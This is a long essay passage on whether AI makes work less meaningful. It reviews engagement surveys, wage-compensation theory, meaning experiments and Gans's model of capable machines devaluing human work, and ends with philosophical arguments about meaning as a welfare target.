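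Managers' support seemed to matter more than how often employees used AI. Engagement was 48 percent among employees whose managers actively supported their team's use of AI, and 30 percent among the rest. It reached 53 percent among frequent users who also had a supportive manager and a clear plan from their organisation. But managers who support their staff with AI probably support them in other ways too, so telling indifferent managers to promote AI probably wouldn't raise engagement by the full 18 points.

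The third-quarter data contain one sign that AI might be involved in the latest fall in engagement. In one quarter, the engagement advantage of organisations with AI shrank from eight points to two among hybrid workers and from five to two among fully remote workers. It stayed at four or five points among on-site workers. Over roughly the same period, fewer employees overall strongly agreed that they knew what was expected of them, or that someone at work cared about them as a person. Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, concludes that employers need to communicate better and support staff more when they introduce AI.

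AI may leave people unsure what their job now is, and those at home may have nobody nearby to ask. Alternatively, the organisations with AI may also have been the ones restructuring or cutting staff that summer. The groups are smaller than the full sample, so their figures are less certain. Gallup also did not assign anyone to get AI or to work from home. The data are consistent with AI having weakened engagement among remote workers, but they can't separate its effect from that of everything else their employers were doing.

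### Surveys that report happier AI users

Other surveys have more positive results, though some were sponsored by companies with products to sell. HR Leader reports on a survey of 3,700 office and other knowledge workers in 11 countries by the Happiness Research Institute and Jabra, which makes headsets and video equipment for offices. Australians who used AI frequently were 26 percent more satisfied with their jobs than those who used it infrequently, and 45 percent more optimistic about their future job satisfaction.

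Only 300 of the participants were Australian, and the comparison has the same problem as the unadjusted Finnish figures. Frequent users probably include more managers and professionals, who would be more satisfied than average even without AI. In Finland, adjusting for such differences removed more than half of the extra satisfaction among AI users.

SAK, a Finnish confederation of trade unions, also found few complaints when it surveyed its members, who reported that AI had seldom made their work faster or more stressful. Unions have more reason than equipment makers to look for harm, which makes the result more convincing. But only 23 percent of these employees used AI at work, so many of the others may not have felt its effects yet.

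### What Americans expect

People are much gloomier about the future of work in general than these reports of their own jobs suggest. In *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 62 percent of American adults expected most available jobs to become dull and unfulfilling, and 52 percent agreed that AI's impact would leave most workers with little control over their futures.

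Sixty-five percent also agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI made their work less meaningful. This is better evidence of how much people think meaning matters than of what they expect AI to do, since someone who expects AI to make work more meaningful could agree too. Among workers, 70 percent said paid work was extremely or very important to their own sense of meaning and purpose.

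Respondents who expected dull jobs may have been thinking of news stories about layoffs, strangers' jobs or AI that doesn't exist yet, so their answers can't show that AI has already made work less meaningful. Their answers also don't conflict with the near-zero averages, which mostly describe what AI had done by 2023 or 2024. In the same survey, two-thirds of workers were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training.

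People who had used a chatbot or similar tool in the previous week were only slightly more hopeful than adults overall. Among these recent users, 30 percent thought AI would make it easier for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives in five years' time, 30 percent thought it would make it harder, and 33 percent expected both equally. Among all adults, 26 percent expected it to become easier and 34 percent harder.

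## Whether pay makes up for lost meaning

Economists' standard reply to the worry that AI will make jobs less meaningful is that employers will have to pay workers more to make up for it. They treat meaning as an amenity, a feature of a job other than pay that workers value, like a short commute. If a job loses an amenity, some workers will leave for jobs that still have it unless the employer raises pay. The extra pay is called a compensating wage differential. Adam Smith explained differences in wages this way in *The Wealth of Nations*, and the economist Sherwin Rosen turned the idea into a formal model in 1986.

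In the simplest version, pay rises until

w₁ + a₁ = w₀ + a₀

where w is pay, a is what the amenity is worth to the worker in money, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after AI.

Suppose the grant writer at the hospital charity earns $40,000 and would give up as much as $2,000 of it to keep the job meaningful. If the AI assistant cuts the value of that meaning to $1,000, the charity has to pay $41,000 to keep the writer.

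Having to pay that raise would give the charity a reason to protect meaning. If the assistant saves $3,000 a year per writer, the charity still gains $2,000 after the raise, and the writer is no worse off. If it saves only $600, the charity loses money by buying it. If writers would keep all of the meaning by drafting the main argument themselves, and this would reduce the savings by $700, the charity should let them, because that costs less than the raise.

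Pay can make up for lost meaning only if people are willing to trade one for the other and the labour market makes employers pay the difference. Many people are willing, though usually not for large amounts. Whether employers have to pay is much less certain. Even full compensation would not bring the meaning back, and whether money is an acceptable substitute is a separate, moral question.

### Pointless work in experiments

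Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, paid 40 Harvard students to build Lego figures. The pay was $2.00 for the first figure and fell by 11 cents for each one after that. Half the students saw their finished figures line up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next one, then handed back the same pieces. Students in the first group built 10.6 figures on average, and those in the second built 7.2. The typical student stopped when the pay fell to $1.01 in the first group and $1.40 in the second, so students whose figures were taken apart typically needed about 40 percent more pay per figure to keep building.

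In a second experiment, 104 MIT students searched pages of random letters for pairs of the letter s, again for falling pay. When the experimenter looked over each page and filed it, they stopped when pay had fallen to an average of 15 cents a page. They stopped at 26 cents when the experimenter put the pages on a pile without looking, and at 28 cents when the pages went straight into a shredder.

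These effects are large, but they come from small groups of students deciding whether to spend a few more minutes on a dull task. A later repeat of the experiment found a difference of 14 percent.

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, asked 2,471 online workers in the United States and India, who didn't know they were in an experiment, to mark cells in medical images. Of those told they were helping researchers identify tumour cells, 80.6 percent completed at least one image, compared with 76.2 percent of those given no explanation and 72.3 percent of those told their work would be thrown away.

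The first group ended up earning $1.34 an hour, 6 cents less than those who got no explanation and 14 cents less than those whose work would be thrown away. But nobody had asked for these wages. The pay per image fell from 10 cents to 2 as people continued, so those who did more images tended to earn less per hour. The quality of the work is better evidence, because people who knew their work would be thrown away found about 7 percent fewer cells. An employer who takes the meaning out of a job may therefore get worse work for the same pay.

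In *Work Meaning and Labor Supply* (2020), Kesternich, Schumacher and colleagues asked 711 Germans for the lowest pay they would accept for a real one-hour job digitising documents. A computer then drew a wage between 9 and 35 euros, and people got the job at that wage if it was at least what they had asked for. Exaggerating could therefore lose them the job but could not raise their pay. Some participants read that the documents would help medical research, and others that nobody was likely to use them again.

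On average, the description did not reliably change how much pay people asked for. In an earlier survey, about a third of respondents had said that contributing to society through their work was very important to them. This group asked for 17.7 percent less to do the useful job. Unemployed people asked for 14 percent more to do it, although those who took it also got 55 percent more done. Kesternich and colleagues suggest that people may ask for more because they want a fair share of the value they create, or because they expect important work to be harder.

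This sample is much more like a workforce than a group of MIT students is. But the contrast was milder, because nobody tore up the documents, and an hour's work for strangers may mean little to the person doing it, no matter how useful it is.

### The price of meaning and of flexibility

Other researchers ask people to choose between imaginary jobs that differ in pay and conditions, then work out how much pay they would give up for each condition. Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023) did this with Americans in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States and Implications*, and checked the answers against the jobs people actually held. De Schouwer and Kesternich (2024) did it with 1,813 Dutch people in *Work Meaning and the Flexibility Puzzle*, which also summarises research on flexible work by the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais. De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues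 (2023) instead asked Dutch and German people for the lowest wage they would accept in each version of a job, in *Work Meaning and Fair Wages*.

| What people would get | Share of pay they would give up | Study |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning** | | |
| More chances to contribute to society | 3.4% | Maestas and colleagues |
| A job that often benefits society | Women 6.7–9.0%, men 4.5–4.8% | De Schouwer and Kesternich |
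| More benefit to other people | Dutch 5.5%, Germans 2.3% | De Schouwer and colleagues |
| **Flexibility** | | |
| Setting their own schedule | 9% | Maestas and colleagues |
| Working from home | 4% | Maestas and colleagues |
| Working from home | 8% | Mas and Pallais |
| No schedule set at the employer's discretion | 20% | Mas and Pallais |
| More flexibility | Germans 9.8% | De Schouwer and colleagues |

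Estimates of what meaning is worth to someone who earns $40,000 range from about $900 to $3,600 a year, so the grant writer's $2,000 is realistic. Most estimates for flexibility are higher. In the University of Oregon's *Study finds job perks may be worth more than a raise*, Mullen says that people would trade about half of their wage to go from the worst overall set of working conditions to the best.

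However, the studies in the table define meaning as benefit to other people, which is close to task significance. AI often leaves that benefit unchanged, but the grant writer loses authorship and some say over the argument. Cassar and Meier's 2018 review connects meaning to the organisation's mission and also to autonomy, competence and relatedness. An estimate of how much pay the mission alone is worth therefore omits the parts of meaning that AI is most likely to change.

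The flexibility estimates don't measure the value of autonomy, because choosing when to work is different from choosing how to do it. But according to Kesternich and colleagues, an earlier version of the American study included estimates of the monetary value of autonomy, training and several other conditions, and people valued all of them more than chances to contribute to society. The Lego experiment also comes closer to what AI does, since the Lego figures were equally useless in both groups and only the experience of building them differed.

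These prices may also be too low because most show what people would pay to gain something, while AI may take away something they already have. Maurer and Wallenius (2026) asked Dutch people aged 45 to 75 about hours, flexibility, physical demands and stress. Respondents demanded substantial extra pay to accept worse conditions but would give up little pay for better ones. If meaning works the same way, the grant writer might have paid $2,000 to get a meaningful job but want much more to give one up.

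People varied widely in De Schouwer and colleagues' study. Fewer than half would accept any pay cut for work that benefited others more, and about 20 percent wanted a raise to do it. Dutch people who cared less than most about fairness would give up 9.6 percent of their pay, compared with 2.7 percent among those who cared more. In Germany, people wanted 5.6 percent more pay when their work brought the employer extra profit. An AI tool that lets each grant writer bring in twice as much money could therefore lead some writers to ask for a raise even if they found the work as meaningful as before.

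### A guaranteed income instead of a job

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked what it would take for people to stop working. The research organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults for him in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Most workers said they would leave their job if they were guaranteed an income equal to their current salary, but one in five said they would stay even if it were 120 percent of their salary. That share was similar for people on low, middle and high incomes (21, 18 and 22 percent), so attachment to work doesn't seem to be limited to the well paid.

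About a third of workers valued their job mainly for purpose, learning or contributing to society, and about a quarter valued it mainly for pay and benefits. The typical worker in the first group wanted to be paid 80 percent of their salary to leave, compared with 70 percent in the second. After Jacobs adjusted for factors such as income, occupation and country, the average gap was only about two percentage points, or five to six when he accounted for people who refused every offer.

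Respondents were weighing income against the whole job, including colleagues, status and a reason to get up in the morning. Some may also have doubted that the income would last, or worried about finding another job later. AI that changes a job leaves many of the job's benefits in place, so the survey can't show how much extra pay would make up for a less meaningful version of the same job. It does show that a sizeable minority consider income alone a poor replacement for work.

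### Why pay may not rise

Society could probably afford to compensate workers for lost wages. Stevenson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, describes a 2017 poll in which none of 41 leading economists disagreed that robots and AI would bring enough benefits to make up for the wages some workers would lose. But the poll did not cover lost meaning, and Stevenson notes that economists are more sceptical about whether anyone would pay the compensation.

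Evidence from real wages is mixed. De Schouwer and colleagues cite Swedish records in which workers in sustainable industries earn 9 percent less than others, as the theory predicts, but also American census data in which non-profit organisations pay no less than companies in general. Maestas and colleagues found that counting working conditions often makes pay gaps between groups larger. If bad conditions usually came with extra pay, the gaps should shrink. The theory could still hold, because people with valuable skills can get both high pay and good conditions, and might earn even more in an unpleasant job. Even so, low-paid workers can't count on extra pay for worse conditions.

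Employers may not have to raise pay to make up for lost meaning, and one reason is that workers lose something by changing jobs. Suppose the grant writer values the lost meaning at $1,000 a year, but leaving the charity would bring a longer commute and lost pension rights, together equivalent to losing $1,500 a year. The writer stays without a raise and bears the whole loss. New applicants have less to lose by going elsewhere, so the charity might have to offer them more. The loss then falls mainly on existing staff, especially those whose skills few other employers need. Workers also hear about only a few vacancies at a time. De Schouwer and Kesternich describe models of job search in which, for reasons like this, differences in pay don't necessarily make up for differences in conditions.

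Some employers also have power over wages because their workers have few alternatives. Suppose the charity is the only employer of grant writers in town. It pays ten writers $40,000 each, and each brings in $50,000, so it has $100,000 left over. Whenever pay and meaning together fall by $1,000, it loses one writer. Leaving aside what the AI assistant saves, the charity has these options after the assistant cuts the value of meaning by $1,000:

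| Raise | Writers who stay | Left over for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 × $10,000 = $90,000 |
| $500 | 9.5 (one goes half-time) | 9.5 × $9,500 = $90,250 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 10 × $9,000 = $90,000 |

The charity does best by making up half of the loss. It ends up $9,750 worse off, so it still has a reason to preserve meaning. But each writer who stays full-time also loses $500, and the charity has no financial reason to consider that loss.

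Workers can't ask for the right raise if they don't know how a tool will change their job. Ariely and colleagues paid another group to guess the result of the Lego experiment. Most of them correctly guessed which students would build more, but on average they expected only about half of the real difference. A grant writer who made the same mistake would ask for a $500 raise instead of $1,000. Early experience with the tool could mislead the writer further, since people who copied from AI in Lee and Yin's experiment enjoyed the first task more even though it felt less meaningful. Until workers notice the loss, they aren't compensated for the part they didn't foresee. If they then quit, the employer has to pay to replace them.

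Pay can also be slow to adjust. Public hospitals and schools often follow fixed pay scales, and union agreements can set wages years ahead. If AI made nursing less meaningful, nurses would get no extra pay to make up for it until the next pay round. If enough of them left, their employers would be short of staff and patients would wait longer. Kesternich and colleagues report that in Germany in 2011, nursing vacancies stayed open for 105 days and elderly care vacancies for 110, compared with 67 for all occupations. AI didn't cause that shortage, but the shortage shows that pay doesn't always rise enough to fill even very useful jobs.

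An employer who can't raise pay could offer recognition instead. *(Non-)monetary incentives and the meaning of work* describes a field experiment in which recognition and meaning partly substituted for each other as sources of motivation. Recognition may therefore help most when the work has little meaning. But the experiment was about motivation, and a writer who works harder after being recognized may still miss the writing that AI has taken over.

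Employers don't have to make up for lost meaning with higher pay if they can replace the workers who miss it. They only have to pay enough to fill the jobs, and some applicants care little about meaning. If a charity can hire someone who is happy to check drafts for $40,000, it has no reason to pay its current grant writer $41,000 to do it. The new employee loses nothing, but the writer, who cared more about meaning, has to accept a worse job or leave, and may not find a better one.

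Finally, the standard reply assumes that workers can move to a job that hasn't changed. If only one charity adopts the assistant, its writers can move to another and earn $40,000 for work that is as meaningful as before. If every charity adopts it, jobs at the other charities are also worth $1,000 less to writers, so no charity has to raise pay to stop its writers from moving to another. Writers bear the loss unless they can leave the occupation, while the charities, and perhaps their patients, keep the savings. Pay may rise years later if fewer people train as grant writers, but that won't help those who have already spent a career at it. The company that sells the assistant to all the charities may not bear the loss either. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled this problem, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026).

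Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey provides a rough check, because it ruled out average effects of chatbots on earnings larger than 2 percent. Full compensation for the grant writer would be a 2.5 percent raise, so if the typical user had lost as much meaning and been fully compensated, the raise should have appeared in the earnings records. Either most users lost less meaning than the grant writer or their employers didn't fully compensate them, but the survey can't show which because it didn't measure meaning.

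## How a capable machine devalues work people still do

AI can make a job less meaningful without doing any of the work, as Gans argues in *Replaceable but Employed* (2026). He assumes that workers value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. A machine that could do the task leaves the usefulness unchanged, but it reduces the difference the worker makes because the result depends less on that worker. This happens even if nobody uses the machine.

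Suppose a pharmacist checks a hospital's prescriptions and stops 1,000 dangerous ones a year. Without the pharmacist, busy doctors would notice 200 of them, so the pharmacist makes a difference of 800. A company then launches a machine that checks prescriptions, and the pharmacist thinks it would catch 900 of the 1,000. The hospital doesn't buy it. The pharmacist still stops 1,000 dangerous prescriptions a year and patients are as safe as before, but the difference the pharmacist makes has shrunk from 800 to 100.

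According to SmarterArticles, an earlier version of the model used the term "perceived fallback" for what workers think would happen without them. In this example it rises from 200 to 900. It depends on what the worker believes, so a machine the pharmacist has never heard of does no harm, but one that doesn't work yet can if the pharmacist expects it to work.

### When the machine becomes cheaper than the worker

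Gans's most surprising result is that a machine can take a job for which it would have been uncompetitive under the conditions that existed before its invention. The following example uses made-up numbers, in thousands of dollars a year.

The pharmacist will stay only if the job is worth 100 in total, counting both pay and meaning. Its usefulness is worth 5 to the pharmacist. The difference the pharmacist makes is worth 8, or 1 for every hundred prescriptions. The hospital therefore has to pay

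100 − 5 − 8 = 87

Running the machine would cost 90, so the hospital has no reason to want it. But once the pharmacist knows about the machine, the personal difference is worth only 1, and the hospital has to pay

100 − 5 − 1 = 94

The machine is now cheaper, although neither it nor the pharmacist has improved at the job. Its developer can charge a fee of up to 4 before the hospital would rather keep the pharmacist.

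At that fee, the hospital pays 94 instead of 87, so it is 7 worse off, and the developer gains 4. The pharmacist moves to another job worth 100 and neither gains nor loses. Together, the three are 3 worse off than before the invention, assuming that the machine protects patients as well as the pharmacist did. A lower fee would divide this loss differently but not change the total, which is the gap between the machine's cost of 90 and the original wage of 87.

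A hospital considering whether to build the machine for itself would compare those same two numbers and decide against it. The developer compares 90 with 94 because its machine competes with the pharmacist who remains after the invention, so part of its income comes from the meaning that the machine removed from the pharmacist's work.

Whether the invention does harm overall depends on how much the machine costs to run. The table leaves out the cost of inventing it.

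| Cost of running the machine | Does the hospital use it? | Highest fee | Change in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Yes | 14 | +7 |
| 90 | Yes | 4 | −3 |
| 100 | No | None | −7 |

If the machine costs 80 to run, the hospital would have wanted it even without the loss of meaning, which the savings outweigh. That loss still accounts for half of the highest possible fee. At 100, the machine does the most harm, even though nobody buys it. Once a machine that costs 90 exists, using it leaves everyone 3 worse off in total, but leaving it unused is worse, at 7. If running costs keep falling, a machine that does harm this year could be worth having in a few years.

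The developer's incentives can also favour building a machine for the more meaningful, lower-paid task. Suppose another employee keeps the hospital's stock records and finds them useful, but doesn't care about making a personal difference. That job pays 95 whether or not a machine could do it. If running such a machine costs 93, the developer can charge at most 2 for it, compared with 4 for the pharmacist's machine. The developer would therefore earn more from the pharmacist's machine, even though it lowers welfare by 3 and the stock machine would raise it by 2.

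Acemoglu and Restrepo (2026) describe a different bias, towards automating better-paid tasks. In their model, automation targets tasks in which workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere. Workers may earn rents because of bargaining, licensing rules or social norms. These rents encourage employers to automate too much. In Gans's model, employers can fill the pharmacist's job at low pay because people like doing it, but only while those people feel needed. Both biases could exist at once, in different parts of the economy.

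### Who bears the loss

The example so far assumes that the hospital pays whatever it takes to keep the pharmacist. If the wage instead stays at the old level of 87, the job is worth 87 + 5 + 1 = 93 to the pharmacist, who loses 7.

That can't last if the pharmacist needs 100 to stay. Gans therefore limits the result. Existing wage contracts shift the loss onto current workers only up to their rent, which is how much better the job is than it has to be to keep them. Suppose the machine costs 100 to run, so the hospital won't use it, and an old contract pays the pharmacist 97. The job was worth 110, so the rent was 10, and the pharmacist can lose 7 and still prefer to stay. If the contract pays 92, the rent is only 5. The pharmacist loses all of it, and the hospital has to raise pay by 2 to keep the pharmacist from resigning.

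Fixed pay can protect a worker's job. If the wage stays at 87 and the pharmacist doesn't leave, the developer still can't sell the hospital a machine that costs 90. A raise to 94 would make up for the lost meaning, but it would also give the hospital a reason to replace the pharmacist.

In practice, wages may not follow either pattern. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on jobs that AI can only partly automate, warns that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation looks credible. The worker's contribution may become more valuable, but the employer also has a better alternative. A hospital could mention the machine in pay talks even if it did not intend to buy it. If that kept wages down, pharmacists would bear more of the loss than they do when wages adjust fully.

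Some hospitals might never use the machine, perhaps because their computer systems are too old. Their pharmacists would still hear about it, so these hospitals would have to pay 94 instead of 87, or their pharmacists would lose out. Economists call this loss an externality, because the developer neither pays for it nor profits from it. It would arise even if another hospital had built the machine for its own use.

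In an earlier abstract, Gans put more weight on publicity, arguing that a developer might profit from demonstrating a machine before licensing it because the demonstration makes human work seem less valuable. Suppose the pharmacist at first thinks the machine would catch 700 dangerous prescriptions. The required wage is then 92, and the developer can charge 2. If an impressive demonstration raises the pharmacist's estimate to 900, the developer can charge 4 for the same machine. The current abstract attributes the loss to the machine's capability and doesn't mention demonstrations, but they would still matter if workers compare themselves only with machines they know about.

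### Doubts about the model

Most workers already know that somebody else could do their job, and many find it meaningful anyway. If another pharmacist would have caught all 1,000 prescriptions, the first pharmacist made no difference even before the machine. Gans's model could still hold, because the second pharmacist would have had to leave another hospital, where more patients would then have received dangerous prescriptions, while a machine can work at both hospitals at once. But few people probably think about their jobs this way, and those who rarely wonder who would replace them lose less of that meaning when a machine could.

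The pharmacist's sense of meaning may also have depended on a mistaken belief. If the doctors would have caught 900 of the prescriptions all along, but the pharmacist believed they would catch 200, learning the truth would take away as much meaning as the machine did. SmarterArticles reports that Gans acknowledges his measure of welfare includes meaning that depends on beliefs a truthful demonstration might correct. Someone who thinks only well-founded meaning counts would leave this loss out.

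But the pharmacist in the original example wasn't mistaken. Before the machine existed, another 800 dangerous prescriptions would have got through without the pharmacist, and the invention changed that. The objection therefore applies only to workers who had overestimated how much others needed them.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm make the related claim that automation creates "achievement gaps" by leaving people with fewer chances for the kind of achievement that makes work meaningful. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, argues that this claim is ambiguous, and that its weak version is only that such gaps may arise. Whether the pharmacist faces one depends on what counts as an achievement. Stopping 1,000 dangerous prescriptions takes as much skill as it did before the machine, so the pharmacist has lost nothing if skill is what makes something an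 achievement, but has lost something if an achievement has to change what happens to patients.

People may also find other reasons to be proud of their work. Suppose the pharmacist starts explaining medicines to patients and values this at 3. The required wage falls from 94 to 91, so the developer can charge at most 1. If the pharmacist values the new activity at more than 4, the pharmacist is cheaper than the machine again. But this works only if the hospital gives the pharmacist time for those conversations.

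*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a common reply to such worries: people can get the benefits of work elsewhere, often from better activities. This is more helpful to someone who has stopped working than to someone who still spends 40 hours a week at the hospital. Some sources of pride are also poor substitutes. People still enjoy being good at chess, although computers have long been better at it, but their pride never came from keeping patients safe.

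A more practical difficulty is that the size of the effect is unknown. In the illustration, the pharmacist loses meaning worth 7, or 8 percent of a wage of 87. Most survey estimates of what people would pay for work that benefits others fall between 2 and 9 percent of pay, and the value of making a difference personally is probably only part of that. If the pharmacist lost 2 instead of 7, the required wage would rise to 89, and a machine that costs 90 would still be more expensive. Only machines costing between 87 and 89 would be both profitable and harmful. Gans's mechanism may therefore lead employers to replace few workers other than those who care unusually strongly about being needed or whose jobs a machine could already do for almost the same price.

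### The slogan experiment

The closest test so far comes from *When AI Does the Work*, for which Nikolova and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people in early 2025. All participants judged the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that AI marketing software had written the slogans, and the rest that a marketing professional had. Participants rated how meaningful the task was, from 1 to 7, before and after judging, and could then suggest a slogan of their own.

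Meaning ratings fell by 0.09 points more among people who thought AI had written the slogans, a small effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. The effect was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the samples from the two countries. When they instead compared final ratings, adjusting for the initial ones, the effect was about 0.05 standard deviations and only marginally significant.

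Doing the task seems to have lowered ratings more than the AI label did. Dutch participants who thought a professional had written the slogans rated the task almost half a point less meaningful after doing it than before, a drop more than five times the effect of the AI label. Many of them may have expected judging slogans about water to be more meaningful than they found it.

The label had a larger effect on effort. About 26 percent of participants suggested a slogan, and the AI label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13 percent. The drop was about 4.5 points among the Dutch and less than 1 point among the Americans, though the difference between countries could be due to chance.

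The effect on meaning was small even though participants had clearly noticed who was supposed to have written the slogans. Those who thought AI had written them trusted the author's ability to write a good slogan about 0.37 standard deviations less. They also rated the same slogans about 0.11 standard deviations lower for creativity and persuasiveness.

The effect also did not vary clearly with age, sex, education or whether people had a job. Only one of 20 comparisons involving personality traits showed a reliable difference, about what one would expect from chance alone. That was in the Netherlands, where the loss of meaning was concentrated among less conscientious people.

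Gans's model concerns what happens when a machine could do a person's own part of the work, while the experiment shows how people react when a machine rather than a person does an earlier part. One group judged slogans that AI had supposedly written, and the comparison group knew that another person had written them. Nobody told participants that AI could do the judging.

The invitation to suggest a slogan comes closer, because AI could do exactly the task participants were considering. People who thought AI had written the slogans offered fewer suggestions, but feeling replaceable doesn't explain this well. They also liked the slogans less, so they had more reason to think a human suggestion would make a difference. They may instead have cared less about a campaign whose organizers hadn't made the effort to hire a writer.

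An earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson, which Nikolova and colleagues summarise, had the opposite result for effort. People who thought ChatGPT had written a short story typed out about 19 percent more words in a follow-up task than people who thought a human had written it. But only those who chose to continue did this task, and copying words is different from suggesting an idea.

Nikolova and colleagues point out in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* that their task was short and that participants never worked with an AI system. They suggest that small effects could add up for workers who often see AI output. The effects could also fade as people get used to AI output.

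Researchers could test Gans's model more directly by giving all participants the same task and truthfully telling half of them that software could do it just as well, but that nobody would use it. They could then ask everyone for the lowest pay they would accept to do the task. If Gans is right, those told about the software should ask for more.

### Workers who fear replacement

Workers who know that AI could do their job may also fear losing it. Surveys show that this fear is common among people under stress, but it is hard to separate the loss of meaning from worries about income in survey data.

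In November 2026, Frontiers in Public Health published a study that surveyed technology workers twice. SmarterArticles reports that workers who saw a greater risk of AI displacing them were more likely to burn out. The researchers linked this to "defensive workaholism", in which people overwork to protect their position. The link was strongest among workers who found their work most meaningful. Коммерсантъ's *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on what appears to be the same study, gives the sample as 337 IT workers in China.

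The finding that meaning strengthened the link between fear and burnout fits Gans's model, since people with the most meaningful work have the most to lose and so should suffer most. But people who love their jobs may also overwork simply because they would hate to be laid off. The finding also doesn't show that fear made the work less meaningful. Burnout could partly cause the fear, if exhausted people are more inclined to see AI as a threat.

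Fear can also make people do less. *AI与人* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a survey across 18 industries by the psychologist Tahira Probst and colleagues. Workers who worried about the future of their occupation found it easier to justify behaviour they would normally think wrong, such as arriving late or browsing the web at work, and reported doing more of it. The pattern was clearer in industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and insurance, than in forestry or construction.

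Both reactions make sense if they depend on what people think effort can achieve. Probst distinguishes losing a job from losing an occupation. A bartender whose bar closes can work at another bar, but a medical transcriptionist may find that software has taken over the work everywhere. Programmers who expect the company to keep its best people have a reason to work late, but they may see little point if they expect programming to disappear as an occupation. The two surveys use self-reports from different countries and industries, though, so they can't show that this is why their results differ.

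*Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* gives an account closer to Gans's. It argues that people get much of their work's meaning from belonging to an occupation, and that AI threatens that meaning when it makes the occupation seem less important or less unique. Work can then feel less meaningful even to someone whose own job is safe. Most research links the threat to stress rather than to a loss of meaning. A review, *Impact of artificial intelligence and work digitalization on mental health*, found that awareness of AI's ability to replace jobs was consistently associated with more stress and lower wellbeing, often because of job insecurity and workload.

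Some people describe a loss of purpose rather than a fear of dismissal. In The Straits Times' *Why AI's gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026), Jennifer Jordan recalls an executive who told her class, "Sometimes, I wonder why I bother going to work at all." Machines were taking on more of the tasks that had once defined his job, and he no longer knew where he fitted in, though he wasn't burnt out in the usual sense.

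His case is one anecdote, and AI was already doing some of his work, so it doesn't show whether a capable machine devalues work even when nobody uses it. People with very secure jobs, such as judges or tenured professors, would be better subjects for a study. If their work came to feel less worthwhile as AI became able to do it, fear of losing their income probably wouldn't be the reason.

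## Whether worker meaning should be a welfare target

An employer has business reasons to care whether its staff find their work worthwhile, since people who think their work is pointless may do it badly or leave. To treat meaning as a welfare target is to go further and count it as valuable in itself, even when it does nothing for output. The case for doing this has four premises:

1. Meaning at work is part of a good life, or a large cause of one.
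2. Choices about how to deploy AI change it predictably.
3. The people who make those choices don't bear the full loss.
4. Counting the loss would do more good than harm.

The argument for making worker meaning a welfare target depends on all of these premises. If meaning did nothing for people's lives, there would be nothing to count. If nobody could predict how a tool would affect meaning, counting it couldn't guide a choice. If employers bore the whole loss, they would take it into account by watching their costs. Even a real, predictable and neglected loss can still be better left out of the calculation, for example if protecting workers from it would lead to patients' deaths.

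### Meaning and the good life

Schwartz (1982), in *Meaningful Work*, argues that governments should act to change jobs that deny workers autonomy. Her example is Adam Smith's pin factory, where making a pin is divided into eighteen operations and many workers do only one. People in such jobs don't choose the goal, the method, the order of the steps or the pace. Schwartz argues that a just society respects all its members as autonomous agents, so nobody should have to work like this. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, explain the harm she has in mind: people systematically denied any meaning in their work lose the ability to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life.

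The warehouse picker whose scanner sets the route and pace has almost exactly the job Schwartz condemns. The grant writer doesn't, because checking a draft still takes judgement. Schwartz's conclusion also depends on the factual claim that routine work damages people's ability to run the rest of their lives. If most pickers competently run families, choirs and union branches, their jobs may still be bad, but not for the reason Schwartz gives.

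Concern for autonomy can also be a reason not to make meaningful work a welfare target. In *Sinnvolle Arbeit und Autonomie* (2012), the philosopher Beate Roessler writes that most political theorists avoid the subject because they want people to decide for themselves what is valuable and doubt that anyone could define meaningful work neutrally. Roessler herself defends meaningful work on grounds of autonomy in *Meaningful Work* (2012). The two sides disagree about whether a job is only something people choose or also shapes their ability to choose.

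Gheaus and Herzog's account covers more jobs than Schwartz's. They name four goods that people seek from work besides money: excellence, contributing to society, community and recognition. A job can provide one without the others. A gravedigger may know that the work matters, but have no colleagues, recognition or sense of mastery.

They argue that an economy is unjust if it prevents people from realising goods that money can't buy and that many people want as an irreplaceable part of their lives. An employer can pay for a new jacket if a machine ruins a worker's old one, but no payment will supply the skill that a worker's job gave them no chance to develop. On this view, a raise from $40,000 to $41,000 might persuade the grant writer to stay, but it wouldn't replace what the job had lost.

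Gheaus and Herzog's argument depends on how much time work takes up. Most people need a job, and it leaves them few other chances to realise the non-monetary goods that work can provide. Both accept that shorter hours or a basic income would greatly weaken the case for providing these goods through paid work.

Other philosophers start from achievement, which Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, call a key part of meaningful work. Scripter distinguishes a weak version of their thesis from a strong one, which holds that automation reduces the possibilities for achievement on balance. A welfare target is justified on these grounds only if something like the strong version is true, at least in the workplace in question. A developer who loses the satisfaction of writing code but builds products that used to be out of reach may have no overall loss.

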